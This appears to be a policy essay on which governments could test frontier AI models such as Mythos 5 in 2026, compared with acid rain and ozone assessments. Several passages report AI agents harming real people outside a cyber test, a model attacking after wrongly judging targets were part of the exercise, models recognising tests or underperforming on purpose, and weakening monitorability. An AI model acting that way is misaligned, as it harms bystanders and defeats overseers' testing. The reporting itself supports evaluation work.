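ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five months since Anthropic's original announcement with the week or so that ENISA waited for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had, which matters because a model's results can vary with its safeguards. ENISA also had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

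### How Britain lost access and got it back

The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch. Anthropic had released it on 1 September to approved Glasswing partners, and comparable American organisations had received access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

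Politico's report on 24 September gave a likelier explanation than a quarrel between AISI and Anthropic. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. The official justified the request on the grounds that the developers are American and that such a review "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

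Anthropic never publicly said that it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI because of this request. But when it announced the model, it wrote that only a set of American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access in the US and abroad. The official's claim of a consistent policy is harder to assess, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release just weeks earlier. That would fit the policy only if American officials had examined Astra first.

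The request seems to have affected more than one model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked the companies to withhold these models from AISI too until American testing was complete.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so Britain could not plan on AISI's access lasting more than two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

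On 11 October, however, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a sign that the administration was softening its stance on international AI safety work. AISI then tested Mythos 5.2 before release, as its December report shows. McBride could still be right about the longer term, since the administration reversed its policy within weeks and could do so again.

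### Why access differed

Haas's method of comparing countries, and the same country at different times, helps to narrow down the causes:

| Comparison | What stayed similar | What differed | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and the AI Office in April | Role in the Safety Report, no power to compel access | Testing record, relationship with Anthropic | Skill or trust |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in May | The EU's staff, record and powers | The developer and its dealings with Washington | Commercial interest or US consent |
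| AISI in April and September | Its skill and legal position | American policy, a security incident at AISI | US consent or trust |
| The EU in April and September | Its limited testing record | Its legal powers, American policy | Law or US consent |

Testing skill probably helped AISI in April. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers while avoiding leaks and bureaucracy. He contrasted AISI's proven record with that of the AI Office, which he called an "unknown quantity". But a long record was neither required for access nor enough to guarantee it. OpenAI offered the AI Office a cyber model despite its short record. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes as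 tiny and without a permanent leader. The White House still wanted American tests to come first.

Trust is difficult to separate from skill, because AISI had gained both by working with the same companies for years. AISI faced a serious setback in July, when agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. It disclosed this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing.

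The American request explains more of what happened than the incident does, though the incident may have had a small effect. Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause, and a cautious developer might have withheld a new hacking model from a laboratory in that position. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra in the same period, and Anthropic was reporting similar failures in its own tests.

US government consent explains the sudden changes in access better than anything else. The EU and Britain both lost access in June when the US imposed export controls, and AISI missed out on models in September around the time of the White House request. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) traces the stricter American approach to an executive order of 2 June and a presidential memorandum four days later. In August, the administration also settled the details of voluntary tests of how well the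 most advanced American models can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

American policy is a weaker explanation for who could test Mythos in April. The US government opposed wider access to the model that spring, yet AISI had access. American officials may have trusted Britain more than the EU, or AISI may have received the model before they began to object. Public evidence does not show which.

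Commercial interest influenced the timing of OpenAI's offer, which made the company look cooperative while Anthropic faced criticism in Brussels. The EU was also deciding whether to apply stricter rules to ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Chandler suggests that OpenAI's government programme is as much about lobbying as anything else. Anthropic also had reasons to be careful with Washington, because the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk and the two were in a legal dispute. Both companies may still have been sincerely concerned about security.

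The law may have helped ENISA get access. Virkkunen had said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would be mandatory from August, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 about six weeks after those powers took effect. But Anthropic had already agreed in principle in June, and the Commission has not said whether political or legal pressure made a difference. The prospect of enforcement could have encouraged the June offer. If it did, ENISA's access would be due to the EU's market power rather than its epistemic authority.

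The AI Office began enforcement with a team of only 36, according to The Next Web. It is unclear what the Commission would do if ENISA found a serious problem in Mythos 5.

AISI's skill and its relationship with Anthropic probably put it ahead in April, and American decisions then determined whether it could stay ahead. The evidence comes mostly from one developer and a few governments, and much of it from anonymous officials. Several conditions also changed at once, particularly for the EU.

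The episode shows that taking part in an assessment was not enough to get access to Mythos, but not whether the Safety Report added anything to AISI's own reputation, because Britain had both. A country with a good laboratory and no part in the report would make a better comparison, but none of the European governments in the dispute fits.

### When a model recognises the test

Models' ability to recognise tests weakens some of these results more than others. By completing the simulated attack, Mythos Preview showed that it could do so, whether or not it knew the network was artificial. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because a model can underperform on purpose. Good behaviour in a test of whether a model would sabotage safety research is also harder to interpret, since the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

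In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test from AISI's July incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems.

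Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence, even though a developer could dismiss it on the grounds that the model believed nobody would be hurt. Their recommendation seems right, because the model's mistaken belief did not make the real people in July any safer.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) deals with oversight after release. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. From its pre-release tests, the institute concludes that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. An assessor could not have established this from published research alone, because the finding depends on the newest models.

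Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers now need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its answers. This could help them detect when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it benefits if companies grant more access, but its argument follows from the difficulty of detecting such recognition from answers alone. Governments with different kinds of access to the same model may therefore not be equally well informed. The EU would learn less about Mythos 5's behaviour from ENISA's tests if ENISA can only send the model questions and read the replies.

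### What the results gave Britain

Other governments and organisations have found AISI useful. The AI Security Institute records that it signed a research-sharing agreement with Australia's institute in May, and that Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI on 30 June. Two months earlier, Germany's cybersecurity agency had been unable to test Mythos. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's testing tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. They also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Companies presumably fixed some of these, which would be a rare case of developers acting on a European government's findings.

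Britain is now trying to turn this reputation into an international agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the UN to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Burnham met Trump on the same visit, two days before Politico revealed the White House request.

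On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks from AI. He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026), one of his questioners, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute's leaders wrote that, on the current course, AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. Burnham called the institute "a global asset".

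The letter was closer to a short scientific assessment than to a test report. It judged where the technology was heading, and the Safety Report and the UN panel had already given similar warnings. Much of its effect on Burnham was probably due to who sent it. The Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* described the senders in a headline as those who know most about AI safety in the world (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*). One headline is weak evidence of standing among governments, but it suggests that AISI's reputation extends beyond Britain.

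Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
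- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The latest budget included another £500 million for work on AI and security, but besides model testing, this must also pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

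Independent checking is the guardrail that would most help the AI Security Institute (AISI), because the institute depends on companies' goodwill. Burnham told the committee that outside experts might even work inside AI companies. Liam Byrne, the member of parliament questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI for safety work. A voluntary compact might not prevent such redactions. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, AISI had said that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

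The EU is a G20 member and already has a law that covers some of the same topics, including incident reporting and outside evaluation. It could offer Britain experience of writing binding rules, while AISI supplies technical knowledge that the AI Office is still building. But the proposal and the draft standards come from Britain, so the EU is starting as a participant in a British project.

AISI's work has given Britain a credible reason to lead these talks, and the G20 presidency gave it the opportunity. No other government has joined the compact yet. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. China is a leading AI developer, and the United States showed in September that it could interrupt the testing that Britain's reputation depends on.

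## Acid rain and ozone as earlier tests of authority through assessment

The White House could interrupt Britain's testing of AI models in September 2026 because American companies held the models. No government could have stopped its neighbours from measuring acid rain, because it fell on their own land. The international agreements on acid rain and the ozone layer therefore show what assessment can achieve when measurement is easier, and they are old enough to show whether states changed their behaviour.

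### From a newspaper article to a monitoring network

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other gases from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in cloud droplets. It kills fish, strips nutrients from soil and damages stone. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in a newspaper that Europe's growing sulphur emissions were making rain and lakes more acidic. Much of his evidence came from a rain-sampling network that another Swedish scientist had started in 1947 to study how the atmosphere fertilises crops.

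Sweden took the matter to the OECD. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, recount that most delegates there considered sulphur a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. They changed their minds when the Swedish delegate pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. Eleven western European countries then jointly studied how sulphur moved, and in 1977 they reported that foreign emissions measurably affected the air in every European country. The researchers also drew up "blame matrices", tables showing how much of each country's pollution landed in each of the others.

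That project grew into EMEP, a shared European monitoring programme. Countries run their own stations using common methods and send the data to a central, open database. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow use the data to calculate where pollution goes. EMEP became part of the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed in 1979. Selin (2013) points out in *Case Study* that politics helped, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had called for East-West cooperation on the environment, energy or transport, and acid rain was a convenient choice.

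The convention required no cuts at first. In 1985 a group of its members agreed to reduce sulphur emissions, or the amount they sent across borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Hordijk's *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without a model that combined costs and damage. Public alarm about dying forests had done more to persuade West Germany, which began cutting emissions almost immediately. Newspapers often exaggerated, and scientists struggled to show that acid rain was the only cause of the damage.

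### How RAINS worked

A flat 30% cut treats sulphur that lands on a sensitive lake the same as sulphur that lands on limestone soil, which neutralises acid. In 1983 researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began building a computer model called RAINS that could take account of the difference. Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, explains the calculation. For sulphur, it has five steps:

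1. **Emissions.** Estimate each country's future emissions from its expected energy use and existing rules. List the ways to reduce them, such as burning low-sulphur coal or cleaning chimney gases, in order of cost.
2. **Deposits.** Divide Europe into squares 150 km across. For each square, multiply every country's emissions by the share that lands there, add the results together, and then add sulphur from natural and distant sources. The shares come from EMEP's measurements and models, averaged over several years of weather.
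3. **Damage threshold.** Compare the deposits with the square's critical load, the amount of acid its ecosystems can take each year without long-term harm. Researchers usually chose a value that would protect 95% of the ecosystem area in the square.
4. **Target.** Decide what share of the gap between current deposits and the critical load to close. The target is the critical load plus whatever part of the gap remains.
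5. **Least cost.** Find the combination of national cuts that meets the target in every square for the lowest total cost.

The fourth step was necessary because meeting every critical load at once would have been too expensive, and in some places impossible. Anton Eliassen, who led EMEP's Oslo modelling centre, suggested closing the gap between acid deposition and the critical load by the same percentage in every grid square. Countries would therefore have to make unequal cuts.

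In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake district receives 40% of A's emissions, 10% of B's and 10 units from elsewhere, for a total of 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 units. The lakes' critical load is 20 units, so deposits exceed it by 40. If governments agree to close half of this gap, deposits must fall by 20 units, to 40.

Cutting one unit of emissions costs €2 million in A and €1 million in B. B looks like the cheaper place to act, but it must cut ten units to spare the lakes one, at a cost of €10 million. A needs to cut only two and a half units, for €5 million. The two countries could meet the target in either of these ways:

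| Plan | A's cut | B's cut | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage for both | 40 units | 40 units | €80 million | €40 million | €120 million |
| Least cost | 50 units | None | €100 million | Nothing | €100 million |

The least-cost plan saves €20 million overall, but A pays €20 million more than under the equal cut. A's government would want to be very sure of the numbers before agreeing. The real calculation was much larger, with about 700 squares and 38 sources of emissions in the version Førsund describes.

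### What negotiators did with the results

In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base new talks on critical loads and asked every member to map its own. The Netherlands coordinated the mapping. Negotiators then asked IIASA in 1992 to compare possible agreements. Selin reproduces the main results from Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann (1999), in *Using computer models in international negotiations*:

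| Scenario | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Annual cost, billion Deutschmarks | Ecosystem area protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |
| 60% cut by every country | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| Closing 60% of the gap | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Final 1994 protocol | 53% | 29 | 90% |

Closing 60% of the gap would have protected more land than a uniform 60% cut and cost 8 billion marks a year less. Hordijk and Amann (2007), who had both led work on RAINS, write in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* that this scenario became the basis, "with minor alterations", for the sulphur protocol that 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994. The alterations appear to have mattered, because in the table the final protocol cost 3 billion marks a year more than the scenario and protected less land. Governments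 had presumably bargained over who would make the largest cuts.

Even so, Førsund calls the protocol the first international agreement with significantly unequal cuts in a pollutant. Those unequal cuts are better evidence of the model's influence than the fall in pollution is. European sulphur emissions have dropped by at least 80% from their peak, but in eastern Europe the large reductions came only when industry collapsed around 1990.

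### Why governments trusted RAINS

IIASA had funding from scientific organisations in both East and West, and the RAINS team came from many countries. Hordijk and Amann think governments would have been more suspicious of a model built only by Swedes or Russians. National experts supplied much of the data and reviewed it with the modellers. Negotiators could also compare RAINS results with those of two other models. Industry groups often criticised the priorities such models produced, but Grennfelt and colleagues note that both industry and governments could check the data themselves.

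In *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, VanDeveer (1998) studied countries on Europe's periphery, many of them formerly communist. He found that they contributed less to the research and had weaker links between the assessments and their own policymaking. He suggests that their officials used the assessments mainly to learn where the most powerful countries intended to take European policy. If so, some governments followed the science because they could learn from it what Germany and others were about to do.

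Both explanations can be true, but the work still shows all four signs of standing. Governments adopted critical loads as a shared term, Nordic countries put acid rain on the agenda, IIASA received national data on energy and costs, and states accepted unequal cuts. IIASA ran no monitoring stations, but it could use EMEP's measurements without a polluter's permission. The standing also belonged to Europe more than to the EU. Norway, Sweden and Austria were outside the EU when governments signed the 1994 protocol, though Sweden and Austria joined the next year.

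### Who measured the ozone hole

The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, agreed in 1980 only to cut their use in aerosols by 30%.

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1956. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* describes how the physicist Jonathan Shanklin worked through a backlog of readings on paper and found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer above Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin and two colleagues published the result in May 1985.

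NASA, the American space agency, had a satellite that could see all of Antarctica. Its team noticed unusually low ozone readings in June 1984, before the British paper came out, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Bhartia and McPeters, who both work at NASA. This contradicts a popular story that NASA's software threw the low readings away and that nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. The software had flagged the readings as outside the expected range. The team then compared them with readings from a trusted American station at the South Pole, which were about twice as high. The station's readings turned out to be wrong, and the team had to wait until October for new ones that confirmed the satellite's.

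In August 1985 the NASA team presented a satellite map showing that the ozone loss covered Antarctica. The first widely noticed evidence had come from an inexpensive instrument with a long record. Japanese scientists had also reported unusually low ozone above their Antarctic station, but few people noticed.

### The European Community before and after Montreal

American agencies also led the assessment. NASA coordinated *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a large international review that the World Meteorological Organization published in 1986. The European Commission was one of its sponsors, so the Community had ample scientific advice when treaty talks began that December.

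The European Community still resisted deep cuts. Its negotiators suggested in *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), a discussion paper for the talks, that countries start by limiting CFC production, possibly to 1986 levels. This would give some protection while scientists, economists and engineers learned more. The paper was not a formal position, but the draft articles that the European Community (1987) circulated in February took the same approach, with expert panels reviewing the science before governments considered anything stricter. Britain, whose scientists had found the ozone hole, was among the most reluctant members.

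Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century, though the United States had pressed for much larger reductions. UKRI, which funds British research, writes that the discovery of the ozone hole "led directly" to the treaty. Bhartia and McPeters are more doubtful, since plans to phase out the chemicals had begun earlier. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, notes that scientists proved CFCs were responsible for the hole only in March 1988, six months after the signing. The discovery probably increased public concern, but negotiators acted before there was agreement on what had caused the hole.

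Scholars differ on what made the agreement possible. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* gives a leading role to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who took evidence to governments and manufacturers. Parson's (2003) *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, part of his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, examines science, assessment and the responses to them separately. This distinction is useful because the Community had access to the same assessment as the United States but drew a more cautious conclusion.

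European governments changed their position once CFCs' role was clear. Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, shows that by October 1988 the British government wanted to cut CFCs by at least 85% and was pressing the rest of the Community to agree. It announced the policy on the day its ozone review group published a second report. The following March, Community ministers agreed to end all CFC use. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that the Community now wanted to lead the world towards a complete phase-out (*W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*).

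Measurement, assessment and political will can therefore come from different places. Britain had an excellent measurement and the Commission had helped pay for the assessment, but Europe did not lead in 1987, because its governments did not want what the evidence seemed to call for. The United States had satellites, assessors and a government that wanted a treaty. When Europeans changed their minds, they could tighten the rules quickly, partly because the protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, which the Community had earlier favoured as a reason to wait.

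### The case for comparing AI with acid rain and ozone

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Bengio and colleagues, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI and used the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels as possible models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still describes the climate panel as a blueprint.

Like air pollution, AI incidents can cross borders, and governments have to act before the evidence is complete. The acid rain convention also shows that rivals can share measurements even when they distrust each other on almost everything else. American and Chinese testing centres using the same methods would be roughly equivalent to EMEP's centres in Oslo and Moscow.

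Ozone is a closer match than acid rain in one respect, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and frontier AI also has few producers. The Community's negotiators argued that production should be controlled because emissions came from too many places to control quickly. Under the 1987 draft articles, governments would report production and trade figures every year to a secretariat, which would publish only the totals to protect commercial secrets. AI developers could report incidents or test results on similar terms, but this would require a legal duty to report, which a scientific panel cannot impose.

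### The case against the comparison

The most serious difference is access. Anyone with a suitable instrument could measure sulphur in rain or ozone overhead, and no chemical company could stop them. Outsiders can test a closed AI model only on terms that its developer, and sometimes the developer's government, will accept. Errors are also easier to find when separate groups take their own measurements. NASA could check its satellite against a ground station, and the British had a separate record, but outsiders had no separate record of how OpenAI trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

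Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas ozone does not change when it is measured. So two laboratories could test a model with the same method, get the same reassuring result and both be wrong.

Speed is another problem. The protocol was signed 11 years after work on RAINS began and 27 years after Odén's article. Sulphur chemistry didn't change in that time, so old measurements remained useful, whereas some of the Safety Report's findings went out of date within months. The ozone case is a little more encouraging, since the Community went from opposing deep cuts to accepting a full phase-out in about two years.

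AI also has no equivalent of a critical load. The RAINS team could express damage in a single unit and estimate how much a forest or lake could withstand. Nobody can yet estimate how much hacking ability a country's hospitals or banks could withstand, or how much a given safeguard would reduce the danger. The capability thresholds that developers set are mostly their own judgements. Without something comparable to steps two and three of RAINS, assessors can warn ministers about a risk but cannot show them what each possible agreement would cost and achieve.

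The politics may also be harder for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for developing countries, and notes that AI moves faster and involves sharper competition. The scientific consensus was only partial, since in 1987 scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Alternatives are harder to find for AI. A refrigerator maker could switch to another chemical and still sell refrigerators, but the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous are often the ones its customers want. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also reports a lack of international consensus on AI's risks.

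These differences weaken the comparison with RAINS more than the comparison with EMEP. A government can help develop common tests without knowing exactly how much risk is acceptable, as the AI Office has done in its joint exercises with other institutes. But EMEP had stable funding under its own protocol and stations that no polluter could close, while the AI testers have no comparable treaty and no guaranteed access to the models.
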